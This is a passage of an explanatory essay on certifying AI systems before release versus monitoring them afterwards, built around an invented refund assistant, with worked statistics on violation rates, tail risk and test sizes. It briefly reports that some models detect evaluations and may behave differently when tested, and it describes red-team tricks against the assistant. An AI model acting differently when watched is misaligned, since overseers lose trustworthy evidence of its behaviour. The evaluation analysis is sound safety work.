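# Monitoring AI systems after release compared with certifying them once beforehand

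## What do certification and monitoring each claim about an AI system?

Certification and post-deployment monitoring are two ways of finding out whether an AI system behaves acceptably. To certify a system, someone examines it once, usually before release, and formally declares that it met certain requirements. To monitor it, someone keeps measuring its results after people start using it. Neither practice began with AI. The vocabulary of certification developed around manufactured goods, and by 2008 software engineers were converging on checking quality throughout a program's delivery, as Rao, Keller and colleagues recount in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026). AI makes both practices harder because a language model may answer the same question differently at different times, and a single system may serve millions of people, some of whom use it for purposes its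 developer never tested.

Suppose that a retailer releases a customer-service assistant in several countries. The assistant answers questions about orders, explains the rules on returns, and grants or refuses refunds. The retailer is invented, but the product is fairly ordinary. The Swedish payments company Klarna had an assistant that handled refunds and returns, worked in 23 markets and more than 35 languages, and held 2.3 million conversations in one month, according to company figures relayed by The Decoder. Before release, the retailer wants to be able to say that its assistant is good enough. A year later, it wants to know whether that is still true.

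### The form of a certificate

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary shared by two international standards bodies, defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that an object meets specified requirements. A laboratory tests some of the object's characteristics by a set procedure, someone reviews whether the tests were suitable and sufficient, and someone decides whether they demonstrate conformity. A body then issues a statement that the object conforms. ISO/IEC calls this certification only if the statement comes from an independent third party, and calls a maker's statement about its own product a "declaration". The European Union's AI Act also uses the term conformity assessment, for the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, and the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page refer to an initial assessment that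 the provider itself carries out. For AI it is therefore more useful to define certification broadly, as a formal finding, made at one time, that a stated version of a system met stated requirements under stated conditions.

A certificate claims that *version v met requirement R under conditions E at time t*. The *Common Criteria Certification Report* (2016), which the Communications Security Establishment, a Canadian government agency, issued for a piece of storage-management software, specifies all four. The version was EMC ViPR SRM 4.0, identified by build number and running on one named release of its underlying platform. A separate document, the security target, listed the requirements. The conditions included a locked facility, reliable timestamps and administrators who are "not careless, wilfully negligent, or hostile". The agency dated its finding 11 August 2016. It passed the software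 but did not endorse it or provide a warranty.

A claim of this kind stays true when the world changes. The finding about version 4.0 is as true today as it was in 2016. But such a claim may no longer apply to the product people are using. The CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?*, a help page on the same certification scheme, gives the example of a product that moves from version 1.0 to 1.0.1. The certificate does not cover the new version, although the scheme has a procedure for carrying assurance across such changes.

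For the retailer's assistant, both the version v and the conditions E are harder to specify than they were for the storage software. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, argues that the object of a deployment decision is the "configured system", meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and operating context. On that view, the retailer has a new version whenever it rewrites the assistant's instructions or raises the sum that the assistant may refund without asking a human. The conditions are harder to specify because the retailer cannot assume that members of the public are well trained and not hostile, as is reasonable for users of software in a locked data centre.

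Pre-release evaluation is the usual evidence for a certificate, but developers also often test systems and publish the results without any certification. Most of this testing takes place in controlled settings. Rao and colleagues consider it valuable but inherently limited, partly because testers cannot reproduce the variety of real interactions and partly because some models have detected that they were being evaluated. A model that detects a test might behave differently during it.

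### The form of a monitoring claim

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a deliberately broad definition of monitoring in the same report by Rao and colleagues. "Post-deployment" covers the period after a system enters "at least partial working operation", and "monitoring" means any type of measurement, potentially continuous, of the system and the components it directly interacts with. The definition excludes studies of how many firms adopt AI or of its effect on the economy. The AI Act's equivalent, the "post-market monitoring system", has a narrower aim. In the European Commission text, it consists of the activities by which providers collect and review experience from use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. A retailer that logged every conversation but never looked at the logs might meet NIST's definition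 but would not meet the AI Act's.

The boundary between monitoring and pre-release evaluation is not sharp. If the retailer tries its assistant on a few hundred real customers for a month, the trial looks like partial operation, and so like monitoring in NIST's sense. Under the AI Act, however, temporary "testing in real-world conditions" does not count as putting the system into service if certain legal safeguards are in place.

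Someone who runs a monitor can make two claims. The first is that *k* of the *n* outcomes checked so far broke a stated constraint, an observed violation rate of *k/n*. The second, inferred from the first, is that the underlying rate is still within some limit *L*, or that it no longer is. If the retailer's staff check 2,000 conversations and find 12 violations, the observed rate is 0.6 per cent. Whether that justifies confidence that the true rate is below a limit of 1 per cent is a statistical question. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes treating the auditing of deployed AI in general this way, as the monitoring of constraint violations under uncertainty.

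Like a certificate, a monitoring claim holds only under certain conditions, but nobody chooses them because they depend on what users happened to do during that period. The 12 violations in 2,000 are not direct evidence about how the assistant would behave in a country where it is not yet on sale, or how next month's version will behave. There is also nothing to count before release, so monitoring can detect a harm only after someone has been exposed to it.

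### Environments, outcomes and value specifications

A system's environment is the set of conditions in which it operates: its users, their inputs, and the tools, institutions and other systems around it. For the assistant, Germany and Japan are different environments, and so are an ordinary week in March and the week after Christmas. A certificate refers to an environment described in advance. Under the AI Act, the provider largely writes that description, because a system's "intended purpose", including its context and conditions of use, is whatever the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

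A system's output, meaning the text or action it produces, is also different from its outcome, meaning what follows for people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a man was booking a flight after his grandmother's death when the chatbot on the airline's website suggested that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively. Employees later told him that the airline did not allow this. According to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*, the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot's accuracy, and awarded him $650.88. The output was one wrong piece of advice, and the outcome was a fare he could not recover without going to a tribunal. If he had read the same advice and then flown with another airline, the output would have been equally wrong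 but would have cost him nothing.

Srivastava argues more generally that a failure and a harm are different events. A safeguard may contain the failure (a payment server can reject any refund above a fixed sum, whatever the assistant has promised), and harm can arise without a failure, through misuse or behaviour that the designers intended. Some harms also don't come from any single output. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) distinguishes a model's primary effects, which are its immediate outputs, from the secondary effects that build up as people use it. Its example is psychological harm from over-reliance on chatbots, which comes from the pattern of interaction over time.

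Before release, testers mostly see outputs, because nobody has acted on them yet. A monitor can in principle observe outcomes, but the retailer's chat logs also show outputs rather than outcomes. The outcomes appear in payment records and customer complaints, some of them weeks later.

Calling an outcome a violation also requires a value specification, an explicit standard for judging it. Suppose the retailer's specification is that each customer receives exactly the refund that local law and the published returns policy entitle them to. A wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment then count equally. A consumer body might count only the refusals and reach a different verdict from the same logs. A similar disagreement arose over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, the news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool discriminated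 against Black defendants, citing racial disparities in its false positive rates, while the developer replied that the tool met another standard of fairness, calibration across groups. Better data would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides were applying different specifications.

### Distribution shift

If conditions never changed, a good test before release would go on being informative indefinitely. Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the conditions under which someone gathered the evidence and those in which people use the system. Let *x* be an input, here a customer's request as it reaches the assistant, and let *y* be the correct resolution of it, "refund due" or "nothing due". The frequency of every combination can be broken up in either of two ways:

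P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* classifies shifts by which of these factors moves.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the right answer to any given input stays the same. The textbook's example is an image classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. This happens to the assistant when it is launched in a country whose customers write in dialect or send photographs of their receipts. A request that merited a refund before still merits one, but the assistant may be worse at reading it.

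In *label shift*, the frequency of each type of outcome (the label, *y*) changes, so P(y) changes, but each type looks the same as before. For example, a disease may become more or less common but cause the same symptoms. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 3 per cent of customers who are owed a refund and wrongly pays 0.2 per cent of those who are not. If refunds are due in a tenth of the test cases, the overall violation rate is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.48 per cent, which is within a limit of 1 per cent. If the retailer then sells a bad batch of kettles and refunds are due in four out of ten requests, the rate rises to 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.32 per cent. This is over the limit, even though the assistant handles each type of request as well as before.

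*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between input and outcome, P(y | x). If a legislature extends the period for returns from 14 days to 30, an assistant should now accept a request on day 20 that it was previously right to refuse. The relation can also vary by place. In the textbook's example, the names Americans use for soft drinks depend on the region. An assistant that applies one country's returns law in another has this problem from its first day.

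Concept shift is hard for a monitor to detect. In the textbook's example, every cat becomes a dog and every dog a cat while the pictures stay the same, so nobody who saw only the pictures could detect the change. Likewise, an engineer who tracks the wording and length of customers' messages may notice a new dialect, but will see no difference on the day the law changes the correct answers. To detect concept shift, someone has to check outcomes against an up-to-date standard.

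Shift can exist before a system is released. The textbook describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men and had taken its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, diet and other differences unrelated to the disease, so the evidence did not match the intended patients even before anyone had used the test. Release can also cause shift. If a lender learned that applicants who wear Oxford shoes repay their loans and began to favor them, other applicants would start wearing Oxfords too. Similarly, customers who discover which phrases get refunds will share them, and a test that ended before release could not have included their messages.

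### Kinds of continuing scrutiny

People use "monitoring" for several activities that respond to different changes. In *continuous measurement*, the retailer checks a steady sample of conversations and keeps a running violation rate. This can detect the faulty kettles, and also the new law if the checkers know about it. It takes the most labour, because somebody has to judge the outcomes.

*Periodic re-testing* repeats a set examination on a schedule. Certifiers have long done this under the name of surveillance, which ISO/IEC define as the systematic repetition of conformity assessment to maintain the validity of a certificate. The issuing body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product no longer conforms. Asking the same test questions each quarter is a good way to detect changes in the assistant, such as those caused by a supplier altering the underlying model, but a poor way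 to detect changes in the customers.

In *event-triggered reassessment*, a particular change triggers a new examination. The AI Act's trigger is a "substantial modification", which in the European Commission text means a change that the initial assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Replacing the language model might well qualify. The kettles would not, because nobody modified the assistant. Srivastava proposes a finer mechanism, in which each piece of evidence has an expiry date and a list of what it depends on. A new payment tool would then void the tests of refund limits but not the language tests. Srivastava states that the proposal has not yet been empirically validated.

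*Incident reporting* starts from a harm. Under the Act, a serious incident includes a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A wrongly refused refund would ordinarily fall far below that threshold, and the Air Canada case came to light because one passenger brought a claim. Incident reports can reveal a type of failure that nobody had thought to measure, but they cannot provide a violation rate because they do not count the uses in which nothing went wrong.

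Few people defend either certification or monitoring alone. Certifiers' own terminology includes surveillance, and the AI Act provides for both conformity assessment and post-market monitoring. On the monitoring side, Rao and colleagues present monitoring as a complement to testing before release, and Vadlamani and colleagues, who think the field relies far too heavily on such testing, accept that it catches certain classes of failure. The dispute is over how much to rely on each. When the retailer wants to open in a fifth country, a regulator could demand months of local testing first, or could allow the launch after a short test if someone watches the refunds and has the power to switch the assistant off. A wrongly refused refund can be paid later with an apology, so the second option is easier to accept for this retailer than for a system whose mistakes nobody can reverse.

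## What is measured when outcomes vary with environment and values?

Before the retailer opens in a fifth country, it and the regulator need to measure how the refund assistant behaves. A single violation rate isn't enough, because the assistant's rate rose when the retailer sold bad kettles and would differ under a consumer body's standard. *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes measuring the whole spread of results. It treats alignment, roughly whether an AI system acts as people want it to, as a property of the distribution of outcomes the system produces across many possible conditions. On this view, someone has to keep evaluating alignment as those conditions change.

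### From environments to an outcome distribution

The model starts with a *scenario generator*, G, a probability distribution over possible environments, or "worlds". For the assistant, one world ω drawn from G might be Germany in the week after Christmas, with a batch of bad kettles on sale and a payment tool that fails one call in fifty.

A *policy*, π, is the rule that turns the information available at each step into an action. Duffey counts human approval as part of the policy but does not assume that approval makes the system safe. Raising the amount the assistant may refund without approval therefore creates a new policy, just as it creates a new version to certify.

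When a policy operates in a world, it produces a *trajectory*, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T), an alternating record of situations and actions over T steps. In one trajectory, a customer writes in, the assistant looks up the order, asks for a photograph and refuses, and the customer complains to her bank. A utility function U(τ; θ) then gives the trajectory a score. The value parameters θ specify the trade-offs, such as how many wrongful payments are as bad as one wrongful refusal. The distribution of trajectories is

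P(τ | π) = ∫∫ P(τ | π, ω, θ) · P_G(ω) · P(θ) dω dθ

and scoring each trajectory turns this into an outcome distribution. The formula averages over values as well as worlds, which assumes that somebody has already decided how much weight each standard deserves.

Nobody can solve this integral for a real assistant, so Duffey estimates it by Monte Carlo simulation. Each run draws a world and a set of values at random, runs the policy and records the result, and this is repeated N times.

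Banerjee and Raju (2026) start from a similar idea in *CENTRY*, defining AI risk as expected harm, R = E[L(ω)], where ω is an outcome and L(ω) is its loss. Because the probabilities of outcomes depend on where and how people use the system, Banerjee and Raju conclude that risk is not an intrinsic property of a model. But their definition reduces the distribution of losses to its mean, and two systems with the same mean can differ greatly in how often they do serious damage.

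### Expected utility, violation rate and tail risk

*Expected utility* is the average score over the N runs:

Ê[U] = (1/N) · Σ U(τᵢ)

Combining outcomes into a single score allows good results to make up for bad ones. For example, a thousand quick, correct refunds by a customer service assistant can outweigh one case in which it emptied a customer's account.

The *violation rate*, p̂, is again the number of violations divided by the number of cases, which are now simulated runs. The retailer's assistant had 12 violations in 2,000 conversations, a rate of 0.6 per cent. Duffey suggests several confidence intervals, including the Wilson interval, a standard one for proportions. At the 95 per cent level, it runs from about 0.34 to 1.05 per cent here. If the limit is 1 per cent, the assistant passes on the point estimate but narrowly fails on the upper end of the interval. Duffey lets the institution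 choose which of the two to use but requires it to record its choice.

A violation can be nearly certain to happen somewhere even when the rate per use is low. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines the *aggregate risk* of n queries as the chance that at least one of them produces the behaviour in question, 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the chance for query i. If an assistant violates a constraint once in a million conversations and holds 2.3 million in a month, as Klarna's did, the chance of at least one violation that month is about 90 per cent. That hardly matters if the violation is a late refund, but aggregate risk is the more relevant figure for a harm that must never happen.

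The violation rate also ignores severity. *Tail risk*, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average loss in the worst α of outcomes, where loss is negative utility. For a continuous distribution, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives it as

CVaR_α = E[L | L ≥ q]

where q is the loss that only a fraction α of outcomes reach or exceed. With α at 5 per cent and 2,000 conversations, the estimate rests on the worst 100. Duffey calculates its interval by bootstrapping: resampling the recorded runs many times and seeing how much the answer moves.

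In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured frequency and severity separately on systems much like the retailer's. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, including τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where the agent issues refunds, changes bookings and processes cancellations. They recorded the share of tasks without a violation and, for the rest, a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The newest models had markedly fewer violations, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. These results cover only 26 airline tasks, and a language model judged them, which the researchers acknowledge as a source of error.

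Rabanser and colleagues then multiply the frequency of violations by their severity to get a safety score, but they leave this score out of their overall reliability average because a good average could hide a rare catastrophe. The safety score can hide one too, since an agent that commits the gravest violation in 1 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits the mildest in 4 per cent. They report frequency and severity alongside the score, and a regulator would need to read both to tell these agents apart.

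### The admissibility rule, worked by hand

Duffey calls a policy *admissible* only if its violation rate is at most ε and its tail risk at most κ. The system then chooses the admissible policy with the highest expected utility. If none is admissible, it refers the decision to a human or does nothing.

The paper illustrates the rule with a toy system that runs for 20 steps. The system starts in a normal state, and each step has a 2 per cent chance, or hazard, of a breakdown into an adverse state that lasts until the end of the run. An aggressive policy earns 1.2 for every normal step and a cautious policy earns 1.0. Both lose 2 for every adverse step, and the aggressive policy loses another 10 at the breakdown. A run violates the constraint if its total utility is −40 or lower.

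This is simple enough to solve without a simulation. Let k be the number of normal steps before the breakdown. The totals are then

aggressive: U = 1.2k − 2(20 − k) − 10 = 3.2k − 50

cautious: U = 1.0k − 2(20 − k) = 3k − 40

The aggressive policy violates the constraint by falling to −40 or below when 3.2k is at most 10. This happens when k is 0, 1, 2 or 3, meaning the breakdown comes within the first four steps. The chance of getting through four steps without a breakdown is 0.98⁴, so the violation rate is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.76 per cent. Duffey's 200,000 simulated runs gave 7.82 per cent, with an interval from 7.70 to 7.92. The cautious policy reaches −40 only if the breakdown comes at the first step, which has a 2 per cent chance.

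Yet the two policies have almost the same average utility, so comparing averages alone gives little reason to prefer either. Over all runs, the exact expected utility is 8.80 for the aggressive policy and 8.86 for the cautious one, and the simulation gave 8.75 and 8.87. In the 66.8 per cent of runs with no breakdown (0.98²⁰), the aggressive policy earns 24 and the cautious one 20.

Tail risk here is the average loss over the worst 5 per cent of runs. For the aggressive policy, these are the runs that break down at the first step (2 per cent of all runs, with a loss of 50), those that break down after one normal step (1.96 per cent, 46.8), and enough of those that break down after two normal steps (43.6) to supply the remaining 1.04 per cent. The average loss is 47.4 for the aggressive policy and 37.6 for the cautious one. Both match the published figures, but the formula printed in the paper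 includes every run tied at the cut-off, which would give 46.8 for the aggressive policy.

Duffey calls the aggressive policy inadmissible on both criteria and the cautious one admissible, but never gives values for ε or κ. Those verdicts hold only if ε is between 2 and 7.8 per cent and κ is between 37.6 and 47.4.

### Changing the environment and the values

Setting ε to 5 per cent and κ to 46 reproduces Duffey's verdicts. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time from this baseline. Each cell gives the result for the aggressive policy first, then the cautious policy.

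| Case | Expected utility | Violation rate | Tail risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: hazard 2%, floor −40 | 8.80 / 8.86 | 7.8% / 2.0% | 47.4 / 37.6 |
| Hazard 1% | 15.87 / 14.08 | 3.9% / 1.0% | 43.5 / 33.9 |
| Hazard 3% | 2.64 / 4.25 | 11.5% / 3.0% | 48.7 / 38.8 |
| Floor −45 | 8.80 / 8.86 | 4.0% / 0% | 47.4 / 37.6 |
| Breakdown penalty 5, not 10 | 10.46 / 8.86 | 4.0% / 2.0% | 42.4 / 37.6 |

If the hazard is 1 per cent per step, the aggressive policy meets both limits and has the higher expected utility, so Duffey's rule would select it. For a hazard of h, the violation rate is 1 − (1 − h)⁴, which reaches 5 per cent when h is about 1.27 per cent. Above that hazard, the policy fails. Because the same policy can pass or fail depending on the hazard, an "admissible" certificate that omits the hazard would be nearly worthless.

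The close match in expected utility also depends on the hazard, h. The two averages are equal only when h is 1/51, or about 1.96 per cent. At lower hazards the aggressive policy has the higher average, and at higher hazards the cautious one does. The example proves that policies with equal averages can have very different tails, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real systems.

Changing the values has more varied effects. If the institution decides that only a total of −45 or lower is unacceptable, the aggressive policy violates the constraint only when k is 0 or 1. Its violation rate drops to 1 − 0.98², about 4 per cent, which is within the 5 per cent limit. Its tail risk remains 47.4, because moving the floor doesn't change how much any run loses. The policy is still inadmissible under the full rule, but an institution that checked only violation rates would have admitted it.

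If the institution instead considers the breakdown itself half as bad and sets the penalty at 5, all three of the aggressive policy's figures improve, and the policy becomes both admissible and preferable. Relabelling the same runs as acceptable is therefore a different decision from revaluing what happened in them, even though both lower the violation rate to 4 per cent.

The violation rate can also depend on the exact wording of the threshold. All the cautious policy's violations end at exactly −40, so if the rule prohibited only totals *below* −40, rather than at or below it, the rate would fall from 2 per cent to zero. Duffey acknowledges that small changes in tolerance can have large effects on which policies are admissible, and treats this as something to examine. This gives the retailer a reason to report how far the bad cases exceed a limit as well as how many there are.

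### Finding failures and estimating their frequency

A tester looking for ways the refund assistant can fail will pretend to have lost a receipt, change language halfway through, or claim that a manager has already approved the payment. If 30 of her 100 conversations end in a wrongful refund, the retailer has a problem to fix. But 30 per cent isn't the rate of wrongful refunds for any population of customers, because she chose conversations that she thought might make the assistant fail.

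*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between finding a disturbance that makes a system fail, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Success at one does not imply success at another. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that methods for finding individual failures tend to converge on one, such as the most likely or most severe, and leave other possible failures unexplored. A search might therefore return hundreds of examples of the lost-receipt trick and none of the manager trick.

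Figures from adversarial testing often blur the distinction. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts to elicit bad behaviour that a judge counts as successful. They argue that two such rates can be meaningfully compared only if each estimates a clearly defined quantity. To define it, testers have to specify what counts as success, which distribution of harmful requests they are sampling from, what the attacker is allowed to do and how they combine repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of working, a tester who makes 50 and reports whether any succeeded will record success about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for a single attempt, even though the model is equally safe in both cases. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) examines the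 criteria for harm and how differences among them affect reported results.

Duffey encourages testers to over-sample dangerous scenarios, provided that any rate they report refers to a declared distribution. Sometimes they can estimate that rate from the same runs by *importance sampling*. They draw scenarios from a distribution Q in which hazards are more common than in the declared distribution P_G, then weight each result by P_G(ω)/Q(ω), so that over-sampled scenarios count for less.

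In the toy example, she could raise the hazard to 20 per cent per step. The aggressive policy would then violate its constraint in 59 per cent of runs. A run with k normal steps before the breakdown has probability 0.98ᵏ × 0.02 in the original scenario and 0.8ᵏ × 0.2 in the new one, so its weight is 0.1 × 1.225ᵏ. The violating runs contribute

0.2 × 0.100 + 0.16 × 0.1225 + 0.128 × 0.1501 + 0.1024 × 0.1838 = 0.0776

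which is the original 7.76 per cent. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the same principle to language models. They sample from a version of a model that they have deliberately made less safe, and reweight the results to estimate how often the original would produce a harmful answer. They also found that ordinary rewording of a question could change that probability by orders of magnitude. An accurate rate for one phrasing therefore says little about the rate among customers, who will phrase the question in many ways.

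Calculating the weights requires known probabilities, which a human tester who invents scenarios can't supply. Duffey suggests treating unweighted results in such cases as conservative upper bounds on the failure rate. That is justified only if the search concentrated on scenarios where the system fails. If a tester spent her whole week on lost receipts, but the assistant's weakness was customers who claimed a manager's approval, she could report a failure rate below the true one.

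### Averages and worst cases

Suppose the assistant's violation rates in its four countries are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 2.4 per cent. The plain average is 0.9 per cent, which is within a limit of 1 per cent even though the worst country's rate is more than twice the limit. If that country has only a twentieth of the customers and the others share the rest equally, the average over customers falls to 0.5 per cent, because it gives less weight to countries with fewer customers.

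The two approaches can diverge even more at the level of single tasks. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) considers N tasks, each repeated under M altered conditions such as noisy instructions or unreliable tools, and defines

average success = (1/NM) · Σᵢ Σₘ sᵢₘ

worst-case success = (1/N) · Σᵢ minₘ sᵢₘ

where s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Imagine ten refund requests, each phrased in ten ways, with the assistant failing on exactly one phrasing of each. Average success is 90 per cent and worst-case success is zero. The average is closer to what a random customer experiences. Someone who can keep rephrasing a request until the assistant gets it wrong is better described by the second figure.

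Taking the worst case has its own drawbacks. In Duffey's toy example, the worst world is an immediate breakdown, in which the aggressive policy loses 50 and the cautious one 40. These losses are the same whether the chance of breakdown is 2 per cent or one in a billion, so a decision-maker who considered only the worst world would always choose the cautious policy and give up 4 units in every run without a breakdown. The worst-case result also depends on how finely someone divides the environments. If the retailer splits its customers into 200 small groups, a few will have high observed rates by chance.

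Tail risk (CVaR) is a compromise between the average loss and the worst case. It equals the average loss when α is 100 per cent and approaches the worst case as α shrinks. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes CVaR equivalently as the expected loss when an adversary changes the probabilities of outcomes to maximise that loss, but can multiply each probability by at most 1/α. When α is 5 per cent, this limit is 20. In the toy example, the adversary raises the probability of immediate breakdown from 2 to 40 per cent and of breakdown after one step from 1.96 to 39.2 per cent, and assigns the remaining 20.8 per cent to breakdown after two steps. The expected loss is 0.4 × 50 + 0.392 × 46.8 + 0.208 × 43.6, which is again 47.4.

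*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) extends the result to decisions made in sequence. The adversary may alter the probabilities at every step, but an overall budget prevents it from imposing the worst case every time. A limit on tail risk therefore offers some protection if the scenario generator's probabilities are wrong, but none against an event the generator omits, because multiplying a probability of zero by twenty still gives zero. If the retailer's scenarios don't include a change in returns law, that change can't affect any of the three measures, however large the simulation.

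### What supports the proposal

Finance and engineering have long used simulation and tail risk, the ingredients of Duffey's proposal, and Duffey does not present Monte Carlo methods as new. There is much less evidence for combining them into a standard for AI. *Admissibility Alignment* is a single-author paper, and its only numerical test is the 20-step toy example, which involves no AI model and varies only the environment. Duffey discusses drifting values, human intervention and pressure from a threatened shutdown, and describes what stress tests reveal about them, but gives no figures. Duffey also argues that any evaluation of an acting system is incomplete "by definition" unless it simulates outcome distributions, but this argument depends on accepting the paper's definition of alignment.

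Selecting the policy with the highest measured utility is also risky if the utility function imperfectly measures what people want. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model the measure as the true goal plus an error. They prove that if the error has heavier tails than the goal, so that very large errors are comparatively common, choosing the highest-scoring options can lead to worse results on the true goal. They roughly estimate that even a measure with a 0.99 correlation with the goal should not be used to select a group smaller than the top 14 per cent. Limits on which policies are admissible have the same weakness if they rely on the same faulty utility function.

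Duffey writes that alignment cannot be "certified once" and presents the method as continuous monitoring after deployment, but anyone could complete the worked example's calculation before release. Its result, that policy π met limits ε and κ under scenarios G on a given date, has the form of a certificate. Duffey's decision procedure also produces a document called a certificate, which records the governance rules, the chosen policy and its measured results. Monitoring would require someone to compare the scenarios with what happens in use and correct them, so repeating the simulation every month with the same G would not be enough. Duffey does require calibration against known conditions and failures, and lists logs of real use as one possible source of scenarios, but the worked example has no real system to calibrate against.

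In the toy model, the hazard is the quantity that needs checking. The 200,000 runs, which assume a hazard of 2 per cent, produce an interval only 0.2 percentage points wide, but that width reflects only the randomness of the simulation. If the true hazard were 3 per cent, the aggressive policy would violate its constraint in 11.5 per cent of runs, far above the published interval of 7.70 to 7.92 per cent. More runs at 2 per cent would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

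## How much can testing before release establish, and when does the result lapse?

A test can establish the most when nothing changes afterwards. Suppose the retailer draws its test conversations at random from those its customers will have, no conversation affects another, its staff judge every outcome correctly, and the assistant stays the same after the test. Even then, the number of test conversations limits what the retailer can conclude.

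### The zero-failure bound

If an assistant breaks a constraint with probability p in each conversation, its chance of getting through n independent conversations without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean test, the retailer can rule out every value of p that would have made a clean result less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value it cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call it the rule of three. If the retailer finds no violations in 3,000 conversations, it can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent. For an assistant that people use 10 million times a day, a rate of 0.1 per cent means 10,000 violations daily.

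The figure is a ceiling, and the true rate may be far lower, or even zero. The 95 per cent describes the method rather than the assistant. A tester who used the method on many systems would set the ceiling below the true rate in at most one test in twenty. A single violation among the 3,000 conversations would raise the ceiling to about 0.16 per cent.

Testing before release is practical for common failures. If the retailer's limit is 1 per cent, 299 clean conversations are enough, and an assistant that fails 1 per cent of the time has practically no chance of getting through 3,000 without a violation. Rare failures require much larger tests. To be confident of less than one violation a day at 10 million daily uses, the retailer would need 30 million clean conversations, or three days of live traffic. An employee who judged one conversation a minute, working 250 eight-hour days a year, would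 need 250 years to judge them all. Jones and colleagues put the usual size of an evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models handle billions a day.

A test set often contains fewer independent tests than its size suggests. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, points out that correlated actions within one episode do not count as independent trials. Ten rewordings of each of 300 refund requests therefore provide less evidence than 3,000 separate requests. Dividing the tests among conditions also leaves less evidence about each one. If the retailer wants a separate bound for ten types of request in each of four countries, it has 75 conversations for each combination. Even if it finds no violations in those 75, the true violation rate could still be almost 4 per cent.

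### Distinguishing two low rates

A test that allows no violations will also reject some good systems. An assistant with a true violation rate of 0.01 per cent, a tenth of the ceiling, would still have at least one violation in 3,000 conversations about a quarter of the time. A fairer test allows a few violations and limits the chances of both rejecting a system whose rate is an acceptable p₀ and approving one whose rate is an unacceptable p₁.

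Singh uses a classical result by Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz, from 1948, for the number of trials such a test needs. Let γ be the chance of rejecting the acceptable system and β the chance of approving the unacceptable one. If the system is in fact acceptable, the average number of trials N satisfies

E[N] ≥ d(1 − γ ‖ β) / d(p₀ ‖ p₁)

where d(x ‖ y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)) measures how easily one can tell a probability of x from a probability of y. The numerator is the amount of evidence the tester needs, and the denominator is the amount that an average trial supplies.

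Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.2 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance of error each way, takes at least about 8,600 trials on average if the true rate is 0.1 per cent, and about 6,900 if it is 0.2 per cent. The first figure is 0.9 × ln 19, or 2.65, divided by 0.000307. The divisor is so small because almost every trial is a success, and a success is nearly as likely at one rate as at the other.

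The bound applies to every possible procedure, including those that stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Rates ten times lower need about ten times as many trials, so distinguishing 0.01 per cent from 0.02 per cent takes some 86,000. Small differences need even more. A retailer that wants to know whether a new version is slightly worse than the old one would need about 560,000 trials to distinguish 0.1 per cent from 0.11 per cent.

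### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone queries

All these calculations treat each conversation as a pass or a fail. A tester can learn more from a test with no failures by measuring how close each conversation came to failing. Jones and colleagues do this by estimating each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. They sample many answers to the same query or, with less computation, compute the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

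Jones and colleagues then convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and plot the score against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score higher. For the riskiest queries, the points often lie close to a straight line. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the larger number of queries expected in use.

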